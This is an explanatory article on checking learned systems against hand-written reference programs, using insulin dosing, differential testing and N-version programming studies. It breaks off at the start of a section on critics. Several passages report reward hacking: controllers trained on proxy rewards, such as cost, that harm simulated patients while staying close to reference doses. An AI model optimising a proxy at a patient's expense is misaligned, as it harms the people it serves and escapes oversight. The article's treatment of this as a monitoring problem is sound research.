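# Running a hand-written reference beside a learned system to check its alignment

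## What a non-learned reference is and what it can check

A reference implementation is a program that does all or part of a learned system's job using explicit rules, formulas or classical algorithms, with no trained parameters. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards, such as a neural network that chooses insulin doses. Engineers can give both the same inputs and compare the outputs, usually to find bugs. Software testers were doing this decades before neural networks became common in products. But a learned system with no bugs may still have learned to competently pursue something other than what its designers wanted, and it is much less clear that a reference would reveal this.

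### An insulin controller and a dosing rule

Insulin dosing is a useful example because both learned and hand-written programs exist for it, and the hand-written kind fits on one line. People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years, while too much pushes it low, which can be dangerous within hours. Many insulin pumps therefore include a calculator for the dose before a meal, known as a bolus. *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations* describes one. The wearer enters a glucose reading and an estimate of the carbohydrate in the meal. The calculator combines these with the insulin still active from earlier doses and three personal settings, then displays a dose that the wearer can accept or override.

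*AIDCare*, a 2026 design for diabetes-care software, gives the full formula for a calculator of this sort:

$$\text{dose} = \min\left(D_{\max},\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{CHO}}{\text{ICR}} + \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{\text{ISF}} - \text{IOB}\right)\right)$$

CHO is the grams of carbohydrate in the meal, and ICR is the grams that one unit of insulin covers. G is the current glucose level, and ISF, the insulin sensitivity factor, is how much one unit lowers it. IOB ("insulin on board") is the insulin still active from earlier doses. The outer terms keep the result between zero and a fixed maximum.

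For one simulated "typical" person, *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* sets the carbohydrate ratio at 15 grams per unit of insulin and the sensitivity at 20 mg/dL per unit. Suppose this person has a glucose level of 180 mg/dL and a target of 120, is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, and has 2 units of insulin still active. The meal needs 60/15 = 4 units, and the high reading needs (180 − 120)/20 = 3 more. Subtracting the 2 active units leaves a dose of 5. A nurse could check that on paper. A reference is appealing mostly because, when its output is wrong, someone can find the term that made it wrong.

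Trained controllers for the same job have reached clinical trials. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) found seven randomized trials of AI-assisted dosing published between 2020 and 2025, and judged the evidence limited by small samples and short follow-up (*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*). In one of them, researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to copy their own hand-designed algorithm, using about 4.5 million simulated days of the algorithm running. Fifteen adults spent 20 hours on each version in a hotel. Their glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The researchers also ran both algorithms at once on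 identical inputs, and the insulin rates differed by 0.031 units per hour on average.

A copy should agree closely with the original, and a large difference would mean that the copying had failed. Other controllers are trained for purposes other than copying. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a dosing advisor trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error against a numerical reward. Its developers wanted it to keep people in the target range for longer than a standard advisor does. A controller trained to improve on the standard method has to disagree with it some of the time.

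Any such comparison needs a tolerance, the largest difference between two outputs that still counts as agreement. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the difference exceeds the tolerance. In another of the seven trials, 99% of a miniature network's small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, so a tolerance of 0.0317 units would give a disagreement rate of about 1%. A reference's coverage is also limited. Coverage is the share of the learned system's inputs, or of the harms the system could do, for which the reference produces a usable answer. The formula above has no term for exercise, so in the hours after a run it is a poor check on one system in the review, which adjusts doses using heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch.

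### The oracle problem and the pseudo-oracle

We can't check the controller's dose directly against the right dose because nobody has the right dose written down. Software testers call any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. The textbook oracle is a list of expected results. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, recalls that testers generalized this to a "reference program" that generates the expected results.

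For some programs no such list can exist. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described these as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Insulin dosing is partly like this. The wearer finds out afterwards whether glucose stayed in range, but cannot repeat the same lunch with a different dose, so the outcome is only indirect evidence of what the best dose was.

In 1981 Martin Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle as a way round the problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as an alternative version of the program produced independently, for example by a different team or in a different programming language. The tester runs both versions, f₁ and f₂, on an input *x* and accepts the result if f₁(x) = f₂(x). N-version programming extends the idea by running several versions together and choosing the output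 by vote.

A hand-written reference beside a learned system is an unusual pseudo-oracle, because the two programs don't share a specification. Normally, two teams of programmers both start from a specification, a written statement of what the program should do. If their programs differ, at least one team has misread the specification or made a slip, unless the specification left the point open. The dosing controller instead has training data, or a reward, which its designers hope will produce the behavior a specification would have described. It can therefore disagree with the reference because the designers rewarded something in training that differs from what they wrote down for the reference, even when neither program contains a slip. This gives the comparison some chance of revealing a wrong objective, but also makes its results harder to interpret.

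### Three jobs for a reference

The least demanding use of a reference is as an offline test oracle. Engineers run it on recorded or simulated inputs before release and study where its outputs differ from the learned system's. The 99% figure for the miniature network came from a retrospective analysis of this kind. Because no one's next dose depends on the result, the reference can be slow, and engineers can set aside inputs it does not cover.

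A live comparator runs while the learned system is in use. The learned system sets the dose, the reference calculates its own, and a difference beyond the tolerance raises an alarm. The reference does not control the pump. In shadow mode, engineers run a system on live inputs and record its outputs without acting on them; either program could be run this way. The Virginia researchers' simultaneous run was similar to a live comparator, but they used it to measure how closely the copy matched the original, not to raise alarms.

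Live comparison can remove the reason for using a learned system. The Virginia network took 1.4 milliseconds per dose, compared with 8.3 for the original, and its developers valued that speed because pumps have weak processors. Running the original as a check would bring the total to 9.7 milliseconds, more than the original needs alone. This may matter in practice, since *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, suggests that the near-term role of machine learning in dosing may be to make proven controllers more efficient.

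The third job is fallback, in which a hand-written program can take control. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor hands control to a simple verified program before safety is lost. In insulin dosing, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* pairs a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a limiter based on model predictive control, a classical method that forecasts glucose from equations and chooses doses accordingly. In one trial that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed, safety limits constrained a median of 5% of an adaptive calculator's recommended doses.

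A reference used as a fallback must be more reliable than one used for the other jobs, because a mistaken takeover gives a patient the wrong dose, while a mistaken alarm only distracts someone. But a fallback only has to be safe while it is in charge. Stopping insulin when glucose is falling fast is reasonable for half an hour, but it would be a terrible way to treat diabetes for a week. Some fallbacks are not non-learned references. For example, the smartwatch system in the review has a safety layer that suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose, and that layer is itself a trained neural network.

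### Which errors show up

On any input, each program can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. The table shows them for the earlier lunch example, where the dosing rule gives 5 units, with a tolerance of half a unit. Nobody knows the values in the "dose needed" column at the time.

| Trained controller | Dosing rule | Dose needed | Who is right | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
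| 5.2 | 5 | 5 | Both | Agreement |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | Only the rule | Alarm |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Only the controller | Alarm |
| 5.1 | 5 | 7 | Neither | Agreement |

In the third row, the wearer has just come back from a run and needs less insulin than usual. The controller accounts for this using heart-rate data, which the rule doesn't have. The alarm looks the same as in the second row, where the controller is about to cause dangerously low blood sugar. The comparison shows only the size of the gap, so somebody has to work out whether the controller or the rule is wrong.

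In the fourth row, the meal contains 90 grams of carbohydrate, but the wearer has entered 60. Both programs use the wrong number and calculate nearly the same wrong dose, so the alarm doesn't sound. It would have sounded if their errors had gone in different directions. Errors can also match for reasons other than a shared input. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator that calculates part of the training reward by running a simplified hand-written glucose model two hours ahead. The controller doesn't use this model once deployed. But if designers later used the same model as their live reference, any error in it would already have shaped the controller, and the two could well be wrong together.

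Barr and colleagues have names for the two ways this can go wrong. They measure every oracle against the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The fourth row makes the comparison unsound and the third makes it incomplete. Even the first row is less certain than it looks, because several doses may keep glucose in range. If 4.2 and 5 units would both do so, a half-unit tolerance raises an alarm when neither the reference nor the learned system is wrong.

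### Faults, drift and misalignment

An alarm caused by an error in the learned system can mean different things. The simplest is a fault, a chance error on particular inputs. Suppose the controller's training data included very few readings above 350, and the controller outputs zero at a reading of 400 with no meal and no active insulin. The dosing rule gives (400 − 120)/20 = 14 units, or the fixed maximum if that is lower. References are best at catching faults like this, because the gap is large and confined to one kind of input, and the rule does this kind of arithmetic well.

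Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the learned system or the world that makes past test results a poor guide. The right settings for a bolus calculator can change for the same person, both within a day and over longer periods. Suppose the wearer takes up exercise, and a unit of insulin now covers 20 grams of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 30. The same lunch needs 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 units. A controller trained on last year's data still outputs about 5, and the rule does too if nobody has changed its settings. The two programs then agree, but both give about 2 units too many. A reference detects this sort of drift only if somebody maintains it, and in *AIDCare* only healthcare providers can change the settings. Once a clinician updates them, the rule gives 3 units and the two programs disagree at the next meal.

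*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses "alignment" to mean how well a model fits its environment, not whether it has the right objectives. The paper's "differential alignment monitor" scores a model against a reference model while the system runs, so it checks for something much closer to drift. The reference can also be very weak. Where little is known about the environment, the paper suggests a uniform distribution, which tests only whether the model does better than chance.

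Misalignment is a learned system's pursuit of something other than what its designers intended. It can start with a well-meant choice of reward. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that a reward for insulin dosing is hard to define because avoiding high glucose conflicts with avoiding low glucose. Designers may settle for a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a simulated insulin controller on a proxy that prioritized saving money, then scored it on the patient's health, where numbers nearer zero are better. Their base policy, an acceptable way of dosing that imitates a hand-written feedback controller, scored −72.6 thousand, while the controller trained on the proxy scored −599.0 thousand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*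 (2025), which uses the same setup, reports that optimizing the proxy failed to minimize the patient's health risk even though the proxy included the cost of hospital visits.

Two further results from Laidlaw and colleagues make it hard to infer misalignment from a disagreement. A controller they trained directly on health scored −43.4 thousand, so it too must have dosed differently from the base policy, and the patient benefited from the difference. They also show a policy whose doses stay close to the base policy's, tending only slightly low, but which leaves typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A comparison of single doses with a half-unit tolerance might never flag such a policy.

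What a gap means also depends on what the designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the same task with the roles reversed. They trained on health risk and took the true goal to be the patient's costs, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Their larger model's treatment cost more, so it was worse by that standard. The dosing rule doesn't include prices. A controller that matched it dose for dose might satisfy designers who care only about glucose and fail a patient who cannot afford the insulin. So a large gap between the controller and the reference can be an improvement, a small one can hide serious harm, and the reference may leave out part of what the designers want. When, then, does disagreement with the reference indicate misalignment?

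## How outputs are compared and what a disagreement shows

Before engineers treat a disagreement as evidence of a wrong objective, they have to rule out more ordinary explanations. Many come from the comparison itself, since a rounding step or a unit conversion error can produce as large a gap as a controller with the wrong objective.

### From input to log entry

Engineers start the comparison by giving both programs the same input. If each program reads the glucose sensor separately, their inputs can differ, because readings a few minutes apart can vary by several mg/dL. Engineers can avoid this by recording one set of values and passing it to both programs. Even then, the dosing rule gets only part of the controller's input if the controller also uses heart-rate data.

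The outputs need a common form before a program can compare them. Suppose the controller sets a rate in units of insulin per hour, while the rule calculates a single dose. A rate of 2 units per hour for 15 minutes delivers the same insulin as a dose of half a unit, but a program that compared 2 with 0.5 would report a large gap. Small choices about format can also change a program's results. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon rewrote the engine that allows or denies requests to its cloud services. To keep the new engine simple, the engineers dropped milliseconds from dates and times. The old engine kept them, so the two engines sometimes gave different decisions on the same request.

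The next step is to measure the distance between the two outputs. For a single dose, the distance is the absolute difference, so outputs of 5.2 and 5 are 0.2 units apart. For an allow-or-deny decision, it is zero if the outputs match and one if they don't. For a long series of numbers, engineers often average the differences, which can hide a rare large one. If 999 doses match exactly and one is 10 units too high, the average difference is 0.01 units, so it makes sense to record the largest difference too.

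Engineers then apply the tolerance, which was half a unit in the lunch example. One unit lowers that wearer's glucose by 20 mg/dL, so half a unit changes it by 10, which hardly matters. For a small child whose glucose falls by 100 per unit, the same half-unit changes it by 50, enough to turn a normal reading into a dangerous one. A tolerance set in mg/dL and converted to units for each person would probably be better.

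The comparison program then logs the input, both outputs, the settings and the version of each program, so that someone can rerun the case and identify the cause. The error might be in the learned system, the reference, the conversion between formats or the specification, or there may be no error.

### Two correct programs on either side of a threshold

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that correct programs can produce completely different outputs. This can happen when a program compares a calculated number with a threshold and does something different on each side of it.

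Suppose a specification requires an insulin pump to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead from the recent rate of change, and to stop insulin if the forecast is below 70 mg/dL. Glucose was 145 fifteen minutes ago and is 120 now, a fall of 25. One program multiplies before it divides, so it predicts a further fall of (25 × 30)/15 = 50. Its forecast is exactly 70, which is not below the limit, and the pump continues at 1 unit per hour. Another program calculates the rate first and rounds it to 1.67 per minute. It predicts a fall of 50.1 and forecasts 69.9, so the pump stops. The forecasts differ by only 0.1 mg/dL, far less than a glucose sensor can measure, but that difference determines whether the pump delivers insulin. Both programs follow the specification, which has no rule for rounding.

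To cover this case, the tolerance on the output would have to be at least 1 unit per hour, which would miss many real faults. A tolerance at the threshold only moves the threshold. If both programs treat any forecast within 0.5 of 70 as equal to 70, they stop insulin below 69.5, and forecasts of 69.55 and 69.45 now fall on different sides. Rounding has the same weakness. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives a theorem that no procedure each program applies on its own can make every pair of close values identical, unless it turns all values into one constant. For example, a procedure that gives 69 and 70 the same result, 70 and 71 the same result, and so on, gives every whole number the same result.

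How long such a disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store from earlier inputs. If each output depends only on the current input, the disagreement ends when glucose moves away from the threshold. Recovery is slower in the chapter's example of an aircraft program that stores a flight mode based on height. Two versions may store different modes near the switching height, but they match again after rechecking the height. In the worst case, one version marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, while another never does. The two can then disagree indefinitely, although neither has a fault.

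Brilliant and colleagues' remedy is a confidence signal, which each program sends when a number it compared was close to a threshold, so that the voting program ignores that output. A trained network has no line of code containing the number 70, so it can't easily send such a signal. The reference can, and engineers could use its signal to mark the log entry as a possible threshold case. They shouldn't simply discard these entries, because a real dosing error would do the most harm when the forecast is near 70.

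Another check is to rerun the reference on slightly different inputs. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, presents a technique like this that he developed with Paul Ammann. They changed a program's inputs by amounts too small to matter and ran it again, hoping to avoid faults that appear only on particular values. The same technique can help diagnose a disagreement. If changing the current reading from 120 to 121 makes the reference switch from no insulin to a full unit per hour, a threshold is the likely cause. A fault could also cause the switch, because Ammann and Knight found that some faults affect only a tiny region of inputs, and a small change can move the input out of that region.

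### What the disagreement rate implies about errors

For outputs that either match exactly or don't, such as allow or deny, the disagreement rate *D* and the reference's error rate *e* together limit how high or low the learned system's error rate *ℓ* can be.

Whenever the learned system is wrong, either the outputs differ or the reference is wrong too, so ℓ ≤ D + e. Whenever the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, so D ≤ ℓ + e, which means that ℓ ≥ D − e. And whenever the reference is wrong, either the outputs differ or the learned system is wrong too, so e ≤ D + ℓ, which means that ℓ ≥ e − D. Together these give

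$$|D - e| \le \ell \le D + e$$

If the programs disagree on 3% of inputs and the reference is wrong on 2%, the learned system is wrong on between 1% and 5%. Its error rate is 1% if it is right whenever the reference is wrong, and 5% if it repeats all the reference's mistakes and is also wrong on every input where the two differ.

That is a wide range, and the true value of ℓ depends on how often both programs are wrong together. For yes-or-no outputs, a lemma in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the share of inputs on which both are wrong as the average of the two error rates minus half the disagreement rate. If ℓ is 5%, this share is 3.5% − 1.5% = 2%, and if ℓ is 1%, it is zero. If the errors were statistically independent, ℓ would be about 1.04%, almost at the bottom of the range, so engineers who assume independence without checking will get an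 optimistic estimate.

When *D* is zero, the formula gives ℓ = e. A perfect match shows that the learned system has the same error rate as the reference, which may not be low.

Often nobody knows *e*. Even then, a 3% disagreement rate means the two error rates add up to at least 3%, so at least one program is wrong on 1.5% of inputs or more. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models that grade other models' work. His alarms need no answer key and never go off falsely, but they show only that at least one grader falls short of a required standard. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) reports a test on 25 pairs of model answers. The graders disagreed so much that they could not both be more than about 46% accurate on every type of verdict. The paper compares these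 alarms to smoke alarms, which don't identify the cause of the smoke, and states that they cannot catch graders that agree and are wrong.

Doses complicate the derivation because small gaps add up. If the controller's dose is 0.4 units from the reference's, and the reference's is 0.4 units from the right dose, the controller can be off by 0.8 units. With a half-unit tolerance, the upper limit still holds if engineers count only the controller's errors of more than one unit. The reference's error rate and the disagreement rate also have to be measured on the same kinds of input. The dosing rule's error rate on adults would be of little use alongside a disagreement rate on children.

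### How far apart hand-written programs can be

Even if people wrote the reference carefully, *e* may not be close to zero. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts tested a similar question in the early 1990s, using commercial software that turns seismic recordings into pictures of underground rock for oil and gas companies. In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) explains that this industry suited the test because competing companies had developed their packages in secret from one another, but had often worked from the same published mathematics.

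Hatton and Roberts ran the same marine survey data through nine packages, all written in Fortran. Each had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment used perhaps 150,000. The main sequence had 14 published algorithms, and a 46-page document fixed their order and every setting. After each algorithm, Hatton and Roberts compared the outputs by averaging how far each package's values were from the mean across all packages. They first corrected an obvious programming error that would have exaggerated the differences, in which some packages had shifted the data by one or two time steps.

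After the first step, which only read the data from tape, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, the limit of the arithmetic. By the fourth comparison point the spread was around 8%, and between the sixth and tenth it was 30–100%. A compression step reduced it to about 20%, but it was back to around 100% by the point where a geologist would start interpreting the picture. Agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, but geologists relied on two or three for some conclusions. Hatton warned that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) reviews the original 1994 paper, which put the growth in disagreement at about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

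Hatton blamed software faults, with good evidence. One package run on different machines had given results that agreed to four figures, so hardware was not the main cause. Several times, the experimenters reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, who each time found a fault and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. Vague specifications increased the disagreement, which was two to seven times as large on algorithms that companies had adapted for themselves. One package was consistently poor, but the package furthest from the others changed from stage to stage, so it would have been hard to pick one of the nine as a reference.

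This was old Fortran, but newer software has similar problems. Wilson also describes a 2019 comparison of programs that process sonar echoes from the seafloor. The programs' results often differed by more than 5 decibels, roughly a factor of three in signal power. Some differences were traced to the programs' scientific assumptions and others to their methods of calculation.

A one-line dosing rule has far fewer places for a fault than 150,000 lines of Fortran. But a reference for a complicated task may have to be long, and its error rate *e* could then easily exceed the learned system's. Hatton and Roberts could also see where the packages diverged, because each one produced an output after every step. A neural network trained to go straight from input to answer usually has no intermediate outputs that correspond to the reference's, so engineers can compare only the final answers.

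### Why most flags are false alarms

Even with a good reference, most disagreements will be over harmless decisions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a learned system makes a million decisions, of which 10 are harmful, and the reference disagrees with 8 of those. If it also disagrees with 2% of the harmless decisions, or about 20,000, then only about 1 in 2,500 disagreements involves a harmful decision.

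A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a decision is harmful forty-fold from 1 in 100,000. But if each flag takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours and still misses two of the 10 harmful decisions. Even if all 10 were flagged, only about 1 flag in 2,000 would mark a harmful decision. To raise that to one in ten while still catching 8, engineers would have to cut disagreement on harmless decisions from 2% to about 0.007%.

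A looser tolerance would remove many false flags and perhaps some real ones. Reviewers could instead start with the decisions furthest from the reference, which works if the most harmful decisions are among them. This approach would fail on the policy Laidlaw and colleagues described, whose doses were only slightly too low.

### Testing production code against a formal model

These odds are much better when the two programs should match exactly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case at Amazon. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application, such as which users can edit a shared list. The team wrote Cedar's core components twice, once as a short, readable model in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and once as production code in Rust, which is about ten times as long. The team used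 the Lean model to prove, for example, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides rules permitting it.

The team then compares the two by differential testing, running both programs on the same generated inputs and looking for any difference in output. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most cover millions of random inputs in that time. The expected disagreement rate is zero, so every disagreement is worth investigating. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, releases a new version of Cedar only if its checks pass.

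Testing found 21 bugs, 10 of them by comparing the model with the code. The production code was not always at fault. In one case, the model rejected valid internet-address notation. In another, the model and the code measured the length of text differently, because one character can take several bytes to store and the specification had not settled how to measure length. The team decided that the feature would confuse users either way, and removed it.

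The results depend heavily on the generated inputs. At one point, 35.5% of the conditions in Cedar's test rules were "true" or "false", which exercised very little of the code. A new generator cut that share to 9.7%. Testing also missed a bug that could make the rule checker run forever, because the inputs that triggered it were rare. The team found it while trying to prove that the checker always stops.

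Live inputs can expose cases that generated ones miss. In the cloud engine project, Chakarov and colleagues found 13 differences between an early specification and the old engine in laboratory tests. Comparing the two on live traffic later exposed seven more, all due to errors or gaps in the specification, including the missing milliseconds. After the team fixed these, the engines agreed on 10<sup>15</sup> inputs. It was easy to decide which output was correct, because customers relied on the old engine's decisions and the new one had to reproduce them.

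Neither of these systems is learned. When engineers want a controller to improve on the dosing rule, they cannot treat every disagreement as a bug, but they can still watch whether the rate of disagreement changes.

### Detecting drift with a running sum

A simple alarm on each day's disagreement rate will miss a small, lasting rise unless engineers set it so low that it also goes off on ordinary bad days. A running sum, known to statisticians as a CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses:

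$$S = \max(0,\ S + d - k)$$

Here *d* is the day's disagreement rate and *k* is a level slightly above normal. On days when *d* is below *k*, the sum *S* falls, but never below zero. Suppose the usual rate is 2% and engineers want to catch a rise to 3%. They set *k* halfway between, at 2.5%, and raise an alarm when *S* passes 2 percentage points. The rise begins on day 5.

| Day | Disagreement rate, *d* (%) | *d* − *k* | *S* |
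|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.3 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | +0.3 | 2.1 (alarm) |

An alarm set to go off at 3.5% on any one day would never have gone off. Raising the limit on *S* from 2 to 4 would reduce false alarms but roughly double the delay. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM charts to AI systems used in clinics. Prathapan has also presented a tool that picks the settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the delay. That tool tracks a measure of performance, which normally requires correct answers, whereas a chart of disagreements needs only the two outputs.

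A rise in disagreement doesn't show what changed. A clinician may have updated the hand-written rule's settings, or the developers may have retrained the learned controller. Perhaps several wearers have taken up running, and neither program has changed. Engineers can narrow down the cause by rerunning both programs on a fixed set of old inputs. If the controller's outputs differ from the ones it gave last month, the controller has changed. If both programs reproduce their old outputs, the change is probably in the inputs. This test doesn't show which program handles the new inputs better.

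Not every change in the inputs is harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a disagreement-based monitor designed to ignore changes that don't make a model worse. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. A steady disagreement rate can also be misleading, because a controller may start making new mistakes just as old disagreements disappear.

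### Settling who is right

Later outcomes can help show which dose was better, although the wearer cannot repeat the lunch with the other program's dose. They can also mislead. If the controller gives too much insulin, and the wearer notices glucose falling and eats something, glucose may stay in range and the bad dose will look fine. Engineers can pool many cases and check whether low glucose is more common after meals where the controller gave much more insulin than the rule recommended. Even then, the controller may give more insulin mainly at meals that are harder to dose for, which could itself explain the low glucose.

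Engineers checking for misalignment need to judge disagreements between the controller and the reference by what they wanted for the patient, not by the proxy reward they used in training. A controller trained to save money will tend to beat the reference in any comparison scored by cost.

Human reviewers can use information that neither program had, such as what the wearer really ate. They should probably not know which program produced which output, in case they favour one. Reviewing a random sample takes much less work than reviewing everything. If the reference is wrong in 120 of 200 sampled disagreements, it is wrong in about 60% of all disagreements, give or take 7 percentage points. But with 8 harmful decisions among 20,008 flags, a sample of 200 would most likely contain none. Reviewers also need to sample cases where the programs agreed. Otherwise they will miss the errors that both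 programs share and won't get a fair estimate of *e*.

The remaining option is to use a third method, such as a glucose simulator that tries both doses on the same virtual patient after the same lunch. Its results are only as accurate as its equations, and it may favour a controller that learned from the same simulator. Engineers can also write another dosing program and go with the majority. Two programs that use the same flawed formula would then outvote a correct one, so the vote is useful only if separately written programs seldom make the same mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus revisited this assumption with AI-written programs, in work that *reliability via n version programming* (2026) discusses.

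## Whether separately written programs fail together

Voting and comparison both depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same inputs. Since the late 1970s, software engineers have debated whether this is true, mostly using evidence from human-written programs. Two studies from 2026 add results for AI-written programs.

### Voting and independence

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978, adapting an old idea from hardware. A hospital can make its power supply more reliable by installing three generators, since three seldom break down at the same time. Installing three copies of a program helps much less because, as Avizienis has pointed out, the copies have the same faults. Chen and Avizienis wanted N separate teams to write the program from one specification. All N versions would run on every input, and a voting program would pass on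 the majority output.

Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, any given pair fails together on one input in a million. There are three pairs, so the majority fails on about three inputs in a million, which is over 300 times less often than a single version. Statistical independence means that learning one version failed on an input doesn't change the chance that another fails on it too. Keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee this, because people who have never met can still find the same step difficult.

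Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that by the mid-1980s people were relying on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Some advocates argued that each version would need less testing because the vote would correct its errors. Others wanted to test software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed, which is the same method as the pseudo-oracle. The Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used another pair to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

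### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

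The students wrote their programs in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They all used a supplied function for comparing decimal numbers, which reduced the kind of disagreements at thresholds that had occurred in an earlier experiment. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a shared set might have filtered out faults that several programs had in common.

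The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the answers they were checked against. It was also a hand-written reference, and a fault common to all 28 would have gone unnoticed. Knight and Leveson thought such a fault very unlikely and pointed out that it would only strengthen their conclusion.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To find out how many joint failures independence would predict, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇. The chance that no program fails on an input is

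$$P_0 = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27})$$

If the programs failed independently, the chance that at least two would fail on the same input is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, where *P*₀ is the chance that none fails and *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs this comes to 127 joint failures, according to *reliability via n version programming*. The observed number was 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

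Any habits shared by students at one university don't explain the result, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs' failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure.

### Why the programs failed on the same inputs

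Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program were often slips, such as typing y[i] where y[j] belonged. The shared ones tended to be subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but with limited precision it gives the wrong answer in borderline cases. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs.

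Knight and Leveson thought these faults arose because the programmers had misunderstood some geometry or numerical analysis, not because of the specification. Two people working separately can easily have the same misunderstanding.

Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures, because certain inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For example, three points almost in a line are difficult for both a formula that calculates an angle and one that calculates a circle.

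Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another cause, called error masking. The launch program contains many steps that output "true" if any one of several conditions is true, so a mistake in calculating one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. The same inputs therefore expose unrelated mistakes in two programs. Bishop's analysis suggests that masking could raise joint failures in this task to tens or even hundreds of times the figure expected if the programs failed independently, and he thinks the task may be something of a worst case.

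The dosing rule also masks errors, because it never outputs less than zero. If glucose is far below target and plenty of insulin is still active, the correct dose is zero. A program with a small mistake in its carbohydrate term still outputs zero, and so does a second program with a mistake in its sensitivity term. Both mistakes show only when the wearer needs insulin.

### The critics and the reply

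Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of their method. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

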